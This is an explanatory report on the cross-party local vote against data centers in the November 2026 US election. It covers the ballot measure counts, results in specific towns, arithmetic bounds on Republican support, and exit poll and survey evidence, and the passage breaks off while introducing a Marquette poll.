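# Cross-party opposition to data centers in the November 2026 US vote

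## Data centers, local ballot measures and the meaning of bipartisan

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten US states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers, which are buildings full of computer servers that store and process data for websites, businesses and artificial intelligence (AI). They voted to limit data centers in 40 of them, according to a count for the election encyclopedia Ballotpedia (Bonatesta 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures*).

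### What a data center is, and why AI made them larger

A data center houses servers, storage devices and network equipment, along with the machinery that cools them. Computing takes about half of the electricity and cooling roughly another 40 percent, according to *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid*, an overview for the US Congress (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt, 2026). Large data centers are called "hyperscale", a term that formally requires at least 5,000 servers and 10,000 square feet, though some cover a million square feet or more. The campus that the developer Vantage planned in Port Washington, Wisconsin, would cover 670 acres and need an estimated 3.5 gigawatts (3,500 megawatts) of power (Ballotpedia News, 2026). The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that the largest data center now under construction could use as much electricity as two million households.

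For two decades, hardly anyone outside the industry thought about data centers, which Fortune (2025) ranked among the most boring infrastructure in tech. Demand for computing rose sharply after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. AI chips also draw far more power in the same space. The power density of AI servers rose elevenfold between 2020 and 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, and by 2027 one rack the size of a large refrigerator could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households.

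Engineers have cut the energy that a single AI task needs by a factor of ten or more each year. Total demand rose anyway, because many more people use AI and because newer uses, such as video generation and AI agents, can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a short text answer. Worldwide, data centers used 17 percent more electricity in 2025 than the year before, and those built for AI used 50 percent more. In the United States, data centers used about 4.7 percent of all electricity in 2024. Lawson and colleagues cite a Department of Energy study that projects a share of between 9.5 and 15.3 percent by 2030, but they also cite analysts who think such projections are too high because developers announce many projects they never build.

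Five companies expected to put more than $700 billion into US data centers in 2026, the Associated Press reporter Levy (2026) wrote in *Here's all the ways that data center controversies have transformed the midterm elections*. The newest sites need huge tracts of land, so developers have moved deep into rural America. About 75 percent of the data centers under construction, and 80 percent of those in planning, are in predominantly Republican states, according to research cited in CBS News' *Data center boom puts Republicans in a bind before midterm elections* (2026). Republican towns therefore ended up voting on data centers partly because developers went there.

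### What a host town gets and gives up

A town that hosts a data center mostly gets tax revenue and construction work. *Data centers are expensive, unpopular* (Mathur and Sharma, 2026) cites figures from Louisiana's economic development agency, which show that over five years Meta's project in Richland Parish should pay construction workers $1.3 billion and bring in almost $1 billion in taxes. The head of Georgia's Chamber of Commerce told Mathur and Sharma that one data center near his home will generate more property tax value than all the county's residents combined. He also counted the small permanent workforce as an advantage because it puts little strain on housing and schools.

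Opponents think the small workforce makes data centers a bad deal. Few jobs remain after construction, and tax breaks often cancel part or all of the fiscal gain, as Tran (2026) notes in *How AI Data Centers Are Shaping Politics*. Residents also worry about water and electricity demand, lost land, strain on the local grid, and noise from cooling systems and generators. Trapnell (2026) lists much the same concerns in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*. Another complaint is secrecy, because many developers ask local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements, which forbid them to reveal details of a project. In Hermantown, Minnesota, Tran writes, officials discussed a Microsoft data center for more than a year before residents learned of it. Tran considers some of the common complaints real and others overstated.

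Some towns welcome data centers. A Maine town of fewer than 5,000 people lost its paper mill in 2023, and with it hundreds of jobs and more than $1 million in tax revenue. When a developer proposed a data center on the old mill site, nobody came to speak for or against it and local authorities approved it unanimously, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation.

Local governments largely decide whether a data center can be built, because cities and counties control zoning, the rules on what owners may build on each piece of land. A conservationist in Virginia told Mathur and Sharma that only local governments can really turn a project down. Opponents therefore took the issue to local ballots.

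### The forms a measure took

A question usually reaches a local ballot when residents collect signatures or a city council puts it there. Residents can collect signatures for an initiative, which proposes a new rule, or a referendum, which lets voters strike down a rule that officials have already passed. The 41 measures used all of these routes and differed considerably in legal force.

Several Ohio cities voted on charter amendments. A charter works as a city's constitution, so a council cannot undo an amendment with an ordinary vote. Rogelberg's *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums* (2026) reports that Sunbury's amendment bans data centers that use 25 megawatts or more, and that its backers had a possible Amazon project in mind. The 25-megawatt threshold comes from a statewide amendment that the group Conserve Ohio hopes to put on the ballot in 2027. The Highland County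 Press' *Data centers go 0-for-21 in ballot initiatives around Ohio* reported that nine Ohio communities passed local measures modeled on the statewide proposal. That limit allows a modest server building but rules out most of what AI developers want to build.

Wilmington, Ohio, rezoned four parcels from rural residential to light industrial for a proposed $6 billion data center. Opponents needed 1,122 valid signatures to challenge the change and filed 1,529, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. Voters decided on each parcel in a separate referendum, so this one project accounts for four of the 41 measures. About 80 percent voted against the rezoning each time.

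Other measures move the final decision from the council to the voters without banning anything. Janesville, Wisconsin, must now hold a vote before it approves any development costing more than $450 million on an industrial site where one developer had proposed an 800-megawatt data center campus. Grove City, Ohio, set its threshold at 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day.

Nine of the 40 wins for the restrict side, meaning the answer that limits data centers, came on advisory questions, which have no legal force. Joliet, Illinois, for example, asked residents whether the city council should approve data centers for AI, and nearly 80 percent said no, according to local reports collected by Miller (2026) in *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda*.

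Bonatesta sorted the measures by what they would do:

| What the measure would do | Measures | Answer that limits data centers |
|---|---|---|
| Ban all data centers | 5 | Yes |
| Ban large ones, or all with narrow exceptions | 12 | Yes |
| Halt development for six months (a moratorium) | 3 | Yes |
| Add zoning rules | 2 | Yes |
| Require voter approval of large projects | 2 | Yes |
| Require financial guarantees from developers | 1 | Yes |
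| Express opposition (advisory) | 2 | Yes |
| Express support (advisory) | 7 | No |
| Uphold a rezoning | 4 | No |
| Allow data centers on city land | 1 | No |
| Uphold terms for talks with a developer | 1 | No |
| Require extra review of some developments (Harwood, North Dakota) | 1 | Yes (the measure lost) |

The last column matters because a "no" was sometimes the vote against data centers. In the clearest case, Question 1 in Boulder City, Nevada, asked whether to allow data centers on roughly 14,000 acres of city-owned land. Supporters wanted new revenue as the city's solar leases expire, and opponents pointed to water and power. *Did anger over data centers lead to Nevada's blue tsunami?* (Heath, 2026) reports that nearly 71 percent voted no. An opponent of data centers in Sunbury would have voted yes. *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), a results tracker from the polling firm Redbud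 Consulting, relabels every answer as "Restrict" or "Allow" so that such results can be added up.

The wording also matters because a voter who dislikes change, or who finds the question confusing, may vote no without holding any view on data centers. Such votes could have added to the restrict side in Boulder City or Wilmington. They cannot explain the whole result, since 27 of the 40 wins needed a majority for yes. The same caution applies to Harwood, the industry's one victory, where voters rejected an extra review step for certain developments, including data centers, which is not the same as endorsing data centers.

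The 41 measures are also not a representative sample of American towns. Most exist because a project, or the prospect of one, had already upset residents, and the law kept other disputes off the ballot. In Independence, Missouri, a judge ruled that residents could not force a vote on a data center's tax break. In Marana, Arizona, the town clerk rejected about 2,800 signatures because the petitions lacked legal descriptions of the land.

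### From zoning dispute to midterm issue

In 2024 the fights were still local. Voters in Warrenton, Virginia, voted out their entire town council after it approved an Amazon data center (Tran), but few people elsewhere had heard of such buildings. President Donald Trump sided with developers in July 2025, signing an executive order to speed up federal permits. That autumn, candidates who campaigned on rising electricity bills won races in Georgia and Virginia. By January 2026, hundreds of Republicans and Democrats were protesting together in rural Hanover County, Virginia (Michigan Public, 2026). In March Trump announced a "Ratepayer Protection Pledge", under which technology companies promise to pay the full cost of the power they use, but the pledge has no enforcement mechanism. In April Port Washington held a vote that Katzenberger (2026), in *Wisconsin city passes nation's first anti-data-center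 referendum*, described as the first of its kind, and about two-thirds of voters backed the restriction. In June Monterey Park, California, permanently banned data centers with 88 percent in favor, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*. New York's Democratic governor, Kathy Hochul, paused state environmental permits for new hyperscale sites in July. In August the Republican governor of Texas, Greg Abbott, ordered a pause until officials had audited the projects waiting to connect to the grid. By then candidates were running on a moratorium, including Francesca Hong in Wisconsin, whose campaign is covered in OPB's *Data centers are a political issue crossing party lines* (2026). Trump kept defending data centers through August, and in November the question was on ballots in ten states.

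### Three claims inside one word

Months before the vote, the Milwaukee comedian Charlie Berens told a meeting in Juneau, Wisconsin, that data centers were "the most bipartisan issue since beer" (RSN, *Opposition to Data Centers*). "Bipartisan" can mean that voters of both parties vote alike, that politicians of both parties back the same policy, or that media outlets and campaign groups on both sides welcome the same result. Any of these can be true without the others.

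Ballots are secret, so a vote count shows how a place voted but not how each person did. In Boulder City, registered Republicans outnumber Democrats by more than two to one. A 71 percent "no" vote there could hardly have happened without many Republican votes, but we can't tell from the count what share of Republicans voted "no", especially since independents voted too. Surveys and exit polls provide more direct evidence because they record people's party as well as their opinion. Gallup found 75 percent of Democrats and 63 percent of Republicans against an AI data center in their area, as Grist reported. However, most survey respondents are judging a hypothetical building, with no local campaign or tax revenue to consider. Vote counts and surveys have different weaknesses, so the evidence for agreement among voters is strongest where the two match.

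Politicians' bills, votes, orders and vetoes are better evidence of bipartisan agreement than their speeches, because two people can complain about the same thing and want different remedies. An analysis in The Washington Post's *Republicans and Democrats now agree on this issue* (2026) found that Republican politicians' public statements on data centers turned sharply negative during 2026. In Congress, though, Democrats and Republicans largely wrote separate bills, and GlobeSt (2026) singled out one by Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal as a case of overlap. A split within each party can also look like agreement between them. Among Democrats, for example, Maine's governor vetoed a moratorium that a Democratic legislature had passed, and less than three months later New York's governor imposed one.

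Boulder City voters rejected Question 1 but re-elected a mayor who was open to a data center, with about 77 percent of the vote, Heath found. Heath also found that the Republican governor did slightly better there than he had in 2022.

**Media and campaign groups.** The evidence for this claim is headlines, articles and press releases. On the right, Betz's (2026) article for Fox Business, *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, tied the result to electricity costs, local control and the rapid growth of AI infrastructure. On the left, Mahoney's (2026) article for the news site Capital B, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, stressed utility costs, pollution and a fight that Black environmental organizations have waged for years. Both described a public backlash but attributed it to partly different causes. An outlet or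 group can describe a backlash without supporting it, so a striking headline is weak evidence of support unless the outlet or group also says what it wants done next.

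## What the vote counts show about Republican and Democratic places

News reports gave several totals for the 2026 data center votes. The people who compiled them included different dates and kinds of vote, but they agreed on who won.

### Why the published totals differ

Bonatesta's figure of 40 out of 41 covers only local ballot measures on November 3. *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026) counts every measure of the year up to November 13, and the restrict side won 46 of those 47. The six additional measures were voted on before November 3, and the restrict side won all six.

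On election night, some outlets gave a total of 45 measures. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* took that number from Redbud Consulting's tracker. At that point the restrict side had won 33 measures, led in six more and lost one, in Harwood, North Dakota. Five places had posted no results. Whalen (2026), *Voters across the country reject data centers*, reported a slightly earlier snapshot of the same tracker, which showed 33 measures passed or leading and about a dozen still unreported. Redbud built its list from Ballotpedia, county election offices and local reporting, which may explain why it was four measures longer than Ballotpedia's. Some accounts gave 43 of 44, a figure of unclear origin that matches neither of Ballotpedia's totals.

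Sources also differ on the number of states. Ballotpedia counted ten, as did CNBC, quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) gave thirteen. The difference is probably due to recalls, which are elections to remove an official before the end of a term. A social media thread that Tom's Hardware quoted on election night also gave thirteen states, and it explicitly included recalls of politicians who had supported data centers. In Piqua, Ohio, residents banned data centers and also recalled the mayor, the vice mayor and one other commissioner for approving a Meta project, according to The Highland County Press. Ballotpedia's 41 measures include the Piqua ban but no recalls.

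All of these lists kept growing, so any total for the whole year needs a date. In September, *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers* (Byrne, 2026) reported 34 measures for November 3, none of them in Maine, New Jersey or North Dakota. Three days after the election, Bonatesta expected three more votes in December: a proposed ban in Mandan, North Dakota, and two votes in Clarksville, Arkansas, on bonds to finance a data center. By mid-November, McCauley had added a fourth, on a moratorium in Hollis, Maine.

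The 41 measures come from at most 38 communities because Wilmington had four referendums. The side favoring restrictions won in all of these communities except Harwood.

### Where the measures were

More than half of the measures were in Ohio. Bonatesta's list, sorted by state, looks like this:

| State | Measures | What they would do | 2024 presidential winner in the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio | 21 | 11 full or partial bans, 4 rezonings, 2 sets of zoning rules, 4 others | Trump |
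| Illinois | 7 | Advise officials (all non-binding) | Harris |
| Maine | 4 | 3 moratoriums, 1 partial ban | Harris |
| Kansas | 3 | Partial bans | Trump |
| California | 1 | Full ban | Harris |
| Florida | 1 | Full ban | Trump |
| Nevada | 1 | Allow data centers on city land | Trump |
| New Jersey | 1 | Advise officials (non-binding) | Harris |
| North Dakota | 1 | Extra review of some developments | Trump |
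| Wisconsin | 1 | Require voter approval of a large project | Trump |

Donald Trump carried six of these states in 2024, and they account for 28 of the 41 measures. The restrict side won 27 of those 28. It also won all 13 measures in the four states that went to the Democratic candidate, Kamala Harris.

The share of measures in states that Trump carried is even larger if we exclude the nine advisory questions, eight of which were in Illinois and New Jersey. Of the 32 measures with legal force, 27 were in states that Trump carried and five were in states that Harris carried (four in Maine and one in California). These returns therefore provide more evidence about Republican places than Democratic ones, even though people often think of opposition to industrial projects as a Democratic cause.

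Statewide results can hide differences between counties, though. Byrne found that four of the seven Illinois measures were in Madison County. Trump won that county, which is near St. Louis. Janesville is in a Wisconsin county that Harris won, although she lost the state.

Ohio's large share of the total is another problem. Nine of the state's measures followed Conserve Ohio's statewide proposal, and Ruddock counts ten towns that the group supported. These towns had similar ballot language, had help from the same campaigners, and voted on the same day after months of the same statewide news, so their ten wins are weaker evidence than ten wins in unconnected places.

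Reporters also disagreed about what some of the Ohio towns had done. Trapnell listed five outright bans in the state (Granville, Hubbard, Urbana, Upper Sandusky and Piqua), but Bonatesta counted only three full bans. Before the vote, The Reporting Project, a local news site, described Granville's measure as a ban on large data centers. Rogelberg wrote that Ashville residents voted to block a campus already under construction, while Bonatesta described the question more narrowly, as a referendum on the terms that guide the village's negotiations with the developer EdgeConneX. These disagreements don't change which side won, but some measures reported as bans may only limit the size of data centers.

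### Results in twelve places

The table below puts the local result next to the 2024 presidential result in the surrounding county. "Restrict share" means the restrict side's percentage of the vote.

| Place | Question | Restrict share | 2024 winner in the county |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilmington, Ohio | Uphold four rezonings for a data center | About 80% on each | Trump, by more than two to one |
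| Urbana, Ohio | Ban data centers | Over 70% | Trump, by more than two to one |
| Piqua, Ohio | Ban data centers | About 67% | Trump, by more than two to one |
| Trenton, Ohio | Ban large data centers | 80% | Trump |
| Pataskala, Ohio | Ban large data centers | Over 70% | Trump |
| Granville, Ohio | Ban large data centers | Over 70% | Trump |
| Sunbury, Ohio | Ban data centers of 25 megawatts or more | Over 70% | Trump |
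| Edgewater, Florida | Ban new data centers | About 77% | Trump |
| Harwood, North Dakota | Require extra review of some developments | Under 50% | Trump |
| Boulder City, Nevada | Allow data centers on city land | About 71% | Harris, narrowly |
| Janesville, Wisconsin | Require voter approval of a large project | Over 50% | Harris |
| Alhambra, California | Ban data centers | About 82% | Harris, by about two to one |

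Some of these shares are more reliable than others. Rogelberg took Trenton's 80 to 20 result from local reporting. *Voters Reject Data Centers In 40 Of 41 Ballot Measures* (Williams, 2026) gives the figures for Alhambra and Edgewater. The figures for Sunbury, Pataskala, Granville and Urbana come from Jessica Baker, a co-founder of Conserve Ohio and an organizer on the winning side, who told Ruddock that these measures passed with more than 70 percent. Baker had an interest in making the wins sound large, but there is no doubt that the measures passed.

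Around four in five voters took the restrict side in both Wilmington, a small city in a county that Trump won by more than two to one, and Alhambra, a suburb in a county that Harris won by about the same ratio. In the table, the restrict side's share does not clearly fall as the surrounding county becomes more Republican, as it should if opposition to data centers were mainly a Democratic position. Piqua's share is lower than Alhambra's, but Trenton's is almost the same.

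These votes are not fully comparable because the questions differ, and a milder measure can attract people who would not support a ban. In Perry, Ohio, more than 87 percent backed a measure requiring developers of data centers that receive tax breaks to take out a bond guaranteeing the tax revenue they have promised. Someone who wants a data center could vote for that measure or for Janesville's voter-approval rule.

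County results can also differ from a town's own vote. Harris won Clark County because of Las Vegas and its suburbs, but Boulder City, in the same county, leans heavily Republican. Granville may be the opposite case, because it is a college village in a county that Trump won easily, and college towns often vote more Democratic than the countryside around them. Precinct returns from each town would be a better guide than the county winner.

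Mahoney reported that 77 percent of voters across all the measures rejected data center development. A national figure like this depends on how small towns are weighted. Redbud's method distinguishes a pooled share, which adds up all the votes, from a typical share, which is the median of the local results. Suppose that 90 of 100 voters in a village choose to restrict, and 6,000 of 10,000 in a city do. The pooled share is 60 percent, because the city supplies nearly all the votes, but the median is 75 percent. The median is more useful for claims about how many places agree, and the pooled share for claims about how many people agree. Neither shows which party those people belong to.

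### What a town's total says about its Republicans

A town's vote total doesn't show exactly how each party's voters voted. If 80 percent of voters in a heavily Republican town vote against data centers, the share of its Republicans who did so could be higher or lower than 80 percent. Statisticians call the mistake of inferring individuals' behavior from a group's average an ecological fallacy. However, the total does limit how each party's voters could have voted, and simple arithmetic is enough to calculate those limits.

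Suppose a town has 1,000 voters, 600 of them Republicans, and 700 people vote to restrict data centers. Even if all 400 of the other voters were among them, the remaining 300 must be Republicans, or half of the 600. All 600 Republicans could also have voted to restrict, together with 100 of the others. The 70 percent total is therefore compatible with anywhere from 50 to 100 percent of Republicans voting to restrict.

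Now suppose that 800 people vote to restrict. The non-Republicans can still supply at most 400 votes, so at least 400 must come from Republicans, and the lower limit on Republican support rises from 50 percent to 67 percent. A ten-point increase in the town's total therefore raises that limit by almost 17 points.

If R is the Republican share of voters and T is the share of all votes for the restrict side, the lowest possible restrict share among Republicans is

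(T − (1 − R)) ÷ R

or zero if that comes out negative. The highest possible share is T ÷ R, or 100 percent if that comes out larger. The lower limit changes with the make-up of the town as follows:

| Republican share of voters | Lowest possible share of Republicans who voted to restrict, if the total is 70% | The same, if the total is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 25% | 50% |
| 50% | 40% | 60% |
| 60% | 50% | 67% |
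| 75% | 60% | 73% |

By this formula, most Republicans in a town must have voted to restrict data centers if the Republican share of voters was more than twice the losing side's share of the vote. In Wilmington, about 20 percent voted for the rezonings, so most Republicans must have voted against them if Republicans made up more than 40 percent of voters. Their share was almost certainly above 40 percent, since the county went for Trump by more than two to one. If two-thirds of Wilmington's voters were Republicans, at least 70 percent of those Republicans voted against the project.

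Piqua is in similarly Republican country, but its result is weaker evidence of Republican support for the ban. About a third of its voters opposed the ban, so Republicans would need to make up more than two-thirds of the electorate before we could be sure that most of them supported it. Most of them may well have supported it, but the vote total alone can't show that. Boulder City is also uncertain, because many voters there belong to neither party. If half of its voters were Republicans, the 71 percent no vote could have been reached with only 42 percent of Republicans voting no.

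In Democratic places, the same arithmetic sets a higher minimum for Democratic support than for Republican support. If a third of Alhambra's voters were Republicans, the ban's 82 percent means that at least 46 percent of Republicans and at least 73 percent of everyone else voted for it. Landslides in Democratic cities are therefore weak evidence that Republicans agree. The case for Republican agreement depends on places in Republican counties, such as Wilmington and Trenton, where the restrict side won by about four to one.

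The lower limits are also deliberately low, because they assume that every non-Republican voted to restrict, which hardly ever happens. In a Gallup survey, 75 percent of Democrats said they would oppose an AI data center in their area. If the same share of non-Republicans in the 1,000-voter town voted to restrict, a 70 percent total implies that 67 percent of Republicans did too. That estimate is more realistic, but it relies on a survey figure, so we can't use it to independently confirm what surveys found.

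### Which towns got to vote

Of the 38 measures that Byrne knew of in September, 31 (82 percent) had qualified through citizens' petitions, and local governments had referred the other seven. A petition needs volunteers who will spend weeks collecting signatures, so the places that voted were mostly places where opponents had already organized.

Residents sometimes also needed lawyers to get a vote. When the council of one city in southwest Ohio refused to certify a petition for a ban, residents went to the state's Supreme Court. The court ruled unanimously for them and found that the council had disregarded the law, according to WYSU's *Data center ban in southwest Ohio city must go before voters* (2026). A month earlier, the same court had ordered Ashville to hand over petitions against its agreement with EdgeConneX. A less determined group in either place would have given up, and there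 would have been no vote.

Petitions failed where opponents were weaker. In Joplin, Missouri, opponents collected about 2,800 of the about 5,000 signatures they needed, according to Ballotpedia. If Joplin had voted anyway, the result might have been closer than in Wilmington. The tally also excludes towns where nobody objects to a data center.

But some towns are missing because opponents got some or all of what they wanted before an election. In Mason, Michigan, residents petitioned against a data center ordinance that they considered too weak, and the city council repealed it instead of sending it to the ballot. So the missing towns include some with little opposition and others where officials changed course early.

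The restrict side also won by wide margins on two questions that local governments put on the ballot themselves, without a petition drive. Ballotpedia listed both in its early count, one in Boulder City and one in Monterey Park, California. Their restrict shares, about 71 and 88 percent, are no smaller than the typical result of a petition. Two cases can't prove much about how the petition process affects results, and a council may refer a question precisely because residents are angry.

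About 70 percent of Americans oppose a data center in their area, according to the Gallup poll that Rogelberg cites. The 77 percent in Mahoney's article is about 7 points higher. We might expect a bigger gap if only unusually hostile towns had voted. The comparison is rough, because people can tell a pollster they are unsure but can only vote yes or no on a ballot measure.

If the selection raised the restrict share by a similar amount in Republican and Democratic places, Wilmington and Alhambra remain comparable. But if Republican towns hold a vote only when their Republicans are unusually hostile to data centers, the returns would overstate opposition among Republicans in other towns, and no calculation from the vote totals could correct the error.

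### A more Democratic electorate than in 2024

The people who voted in "Trump towns" in November 2026 probably did not resemble those who voted there in November 2024, so the label may not fit the 2026 voters. Democrats gained a net 262 state legislative seats nationwide by the count in Bonatesta's newsletter, and Republicans had not gained ground in any chamber. Republicans lost their supermajorities in the Ohio House and the Kansas House, and Ohio elected a Democrat, Sherrod Brown, to the US Senate.

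A swing like this can come from changes in turnout, with some 2024 Trump voters staying home and more Democrats voting, or from people who voted in both elections switching sides. Changes in turnout make a town's 2024 result a poor description of its 2026 voters. Switching doesn't alter who voted, but it raises the question of whether a Trump voter who has just chosen a Democratic senator still counts as a Republican. Seat gains don't show how much of each occurred.

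*2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers* (Kasler, 2026) reported that Ohio had record turnout in November. This makes it less likely that the 21 Ohio results reflect only a small, motivated minority, but Democrats may still have made up a larger share of voters than usual.

A change in the electorate would matter less where the vote to restrict was larger. Suppose that in the town where 60 percent of voters are Republicans, that share had fallen to 54 percent by 2026. With a 70 percent vote to restrict, the lowest possible share among Republicans would drop from 50 to 44 percent, so we could no longer be sure that half of them agreed. With an 80 percent vote, it would drop from 67 to 63 percent, still a majority.

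Even if Republicans were only half of the people who voted in Wilmington, at least 60 percent of them must have opposed the rezonings. Trenton's result gives the same figure. The finding is less secure for Sunbury and Pataskala if their opposition shares were only a little above 70 percent, because the results would then guarantee that most Republicans were opposed only if Republicans made up at least about 60 percent of voters. Piqua's result barely guaranteed a majority of Republicans to begin with.

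Boulder City's results test the turnout explanation more directly. The Republican governor did slightly better there than in 2022, so a Democratic surge is unlikely to explain the town's vote against data centers, though one town's results can't show whether the same is true in Ohio.

### The votes held before November

Votes earlier in the year help with the same problem because they preceded the November surge. Ballotpedia's *Massachusetts initiative would require local voter approval and other conditions* reports that the side favoring restrictions won all four votes held by August 11. Two were in Wisconsin, one in California and one in Michigan, based on a comparison of Byrne's September list with the November results. Two more votes followed before November 3.

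The April vote in Port Washington, Wisconsin, is the best documented. The ballot question asked whether the city should need voters' approval before creating a tax incremental district worth more than $10 million, and it didn't mention data centers. In such a district, a city uses future property tax revenue from a development to pay for roads, pipes and other costs of building it. The measure passed by 2,710 votes to 1,371, or 66 percent to 34. Krawczyk (2026) explained in *Data centers are on the ballot in 2026* that the measure was a response to a $15 billion project for OpenAI and Oracle but came too late to affect it.

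Krawczyk noted that Port Washington is in Ozaukee County, which has voted Republican for more than twenty years. So a Republican area supported a restriction seven months before the Democratic gains of November. But the margin was modest. If 55 percent of voters were Republicans, as few as 39 percent of them could have supported the measure. April elections also draw fewer voters than November ones, and those who turn out may be the people who care most about the local dispute. The question was about tax districts, so a resident who dislikes subsidies for large companies could have voted yes without objecting to data centers.

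Monterey Park, a city of 60,000 people less than ten miles from downtown Los Angeles (Baustin, 2026, *California city on track to pass ballot measure banning data centers*), approved its ban in June with 88 percent of the vote, 22 points above Port Washington's share. Monterey Park is a Democratic suburb and Port Washington a Republican one, but we can't separate the effect of party from the effect of the question, because Monterey Park voted directly on data centers and Port Washington voted on a rule about public money. Alhambra and Wilmington are easier to compare because both voted on data center development, and the gap between them was only about two points.

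Festus, Missouri, held no ballot measure and isn't in the totals, but its council election in April, more than six months before the midterms, supports the same conclusion as Port Washington's vote. Residents removed every incumbent who was up for election, in large part because the council had approved a $6 billion data center. Festus is in Jefferson County, which voted overwhelmingly Republican in 2024. A council election is a less direct measure of opposition to data centers than a referendum, because people vote on candidates for many reasons.

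## What exit polls and surveys show about voters of each party

Vote totals can show the minimum level of Republican opposition to data centers in a few towns, but surveys measure that opposition directly. Exit polls, in which pollsters question people who have just voted, are the surveys closest to the election.

### The exit polls

In the CBS News exit poll, 76 percent of people who voted in November 2026 opposed a data center in their community. Alex Lundry, who built the Data Centers on the Ballot tracker, reports in *Data Center Doldrums* (2026) that 87 percent of Democrats, 78 percent of independents and 62 percent of Republicans were opposed. Lundry adds that majorities of urban, suburban and rural voters were also opposed.

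CBS also polled voters in the states with the closest Senate races, and large majorities in all of them opposed a local data center, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). The question was about the voter's own community, so the answers don't measure how many people would stop construction nationwide or how they feel about AI.

The party gap, the difference between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who hold a view, was 25 points. That is large, but most people in both parties were on the same side.

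CBS News also reported that most opponents of data centers voted for Democrats, which is consistent with most Republicans opposing them. In a hypothetical group of 36 Democrats, 36 Republicans and 28 independents, the exit poll's rates imply that about 31 of the Democrats, 22 of the Republicans and 22 of the independents would oppose a local data center. Republicans would make up only about three in ten of those opponents. The rest lean heavily toward Democratic candidates, so opponents as a group do too.

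Like CBS, NBC News found 76 percent of voters opposed, and the AP Voter Poll found about three-quarters opposed, with majorities in both red and blue states (Lundry). The AP poll surveyed about 80,000 voters in all 50 states (PBS News, *AP Voter Poll*, 2026). But in 2025 a single research company, SSRS, did the polling for CBS, NBC, the AP and three other news organizations (CBS News, 2025). If they shared interviews again in 2026, the three results are closer to one measurement than to three independent ones.

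Exit polls also miss people who did not vote, and the 2026 electorate was unusually Democratic, which probably raised the overall figure of 76 percent. The effect on the Republican figure should have been smaller, since it covers only Republicans. But that figure leaves out people who had become so unhappy with the party that they no longer called themselves Republicans.

### Was it a top issue?

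A voter can dislike data centers and still choose a candidate for other reasons. Pollsters therefore distinguish the direction of an opinion (for or against) from its salience, which is how much the issue matters to that choice.

The day after the election, Christian Britschgi of the libertarian magazine Reason published *It Was a Data Center Election After All*. Its subtitle claimed that a majority of voters had told exit pollsters data centers were "a top issue". In the article, Britschgi wrote more carefully that a majority had called AI data centers either crucial or a major factor in their vote.

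In NBC's exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial (23 percent) or major (33 percent) factor in their vote for Congress. But voters could give these ratings to many issues, and several ranked well above data centers. About 90 percent called government corruption a crucial or major factor, and 89 percent said the same of the cost of living, 74 percent of the war in Iran, and 73 percent of immigration enforcement.

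Voters who have to pick one issue rarely pick this one:

| Poll | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll, November | Was it a crucial or major factor in your vote? | 56% |
| AP Voter Poll, November | Was it crucial? | About 25% |
| Marquette, Wisconsin, August | Which issue matters most to you? | 5% |
| NBC, October | Which is the most important issue facing the country? | 3% |
| TrueDot, October | Which issue is most important to your vote? | 3% |

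TrueDot's national survey of 1,952 registered voters, which OpenAI paid for, included an experiment that explains part of the spread. The pollsters randomly split the sample in half and asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote. In that half, 57 percent answered "a lot" or "some". They first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked how much only if they said yes. In that half, 33 percent reported any influence. OpenAI has an obvious interest in a low number, but the comparison between the two halves doesn't depend on who paid. Lundry notes that many people will say an issue had some influence when asked how much it mattered, but will say it didn't matter when given an easy chance to.

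The Republican polling firm Cygnal got an even lower figure after the election. Its founder, Brent Buchanan, said AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1 percent (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). Yet when Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. So voters who rank AI last as a reason to choose a candidate may still want strict rules for it.

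Britschgi responded to the October figure of 3 percent by arguing that nobody would have named data centers in 2024, and that anger about them feeds into anger about prices, which many voters did name. That is plausible, but a question that makes people choose between "data centers" and "cost of living" can't test it, because a person worried about a power bill could reasonably pick either.

The low priority voters gave data centers also helps explain why local ballot measures and candidate elections turned out differently. A local measure on data centers covers only that issue, so an opinion that would hardly affect someone's vote for senator can decide their vote on the measure.

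### How wide the party gap was

Polls earlier in the year usually found majorities of both parties against local data centers, but the size of the gap varied a lot.

From March 2 to 18, Gallup asked Americans for the first time about having an AI data center in their area, and 71 percent were opposed. According to Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, majorities of both parties were opposed, but 56 percent of Democrats were strongly opposed, compared with 39 percent of Republicans.

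The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg center surveyed 1,320 adult citizens between June 16 and July 19 and found that 61 percent opposed local data centers, including 69 percent of Democrats, 54 percent of Republicans and 53 percent of independents (Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026)). A University of Virginia survey of more than 3,200 adults, published in June, also found that majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans opposed local construction, with Republicans the least opposed (University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026)).

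A July poll by Politico and the firm Public First is the main exception to surveys showing that most Republicans oppose data centers. It found that 53 percent of people who had voted for Kamala Harris opposed a data center within three miles of their home, compared with 33 percent of Trump voters (Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers, though popularity is low*).

In Wisconsin, the Marquette Law School Poll interviewed 891 registered voters from August 12 to 20. It asked whether the costs of data centers outweigh the benefits, and separately whether to ban their construction for at least a year. The university's news service, Marquette Today, published the results.

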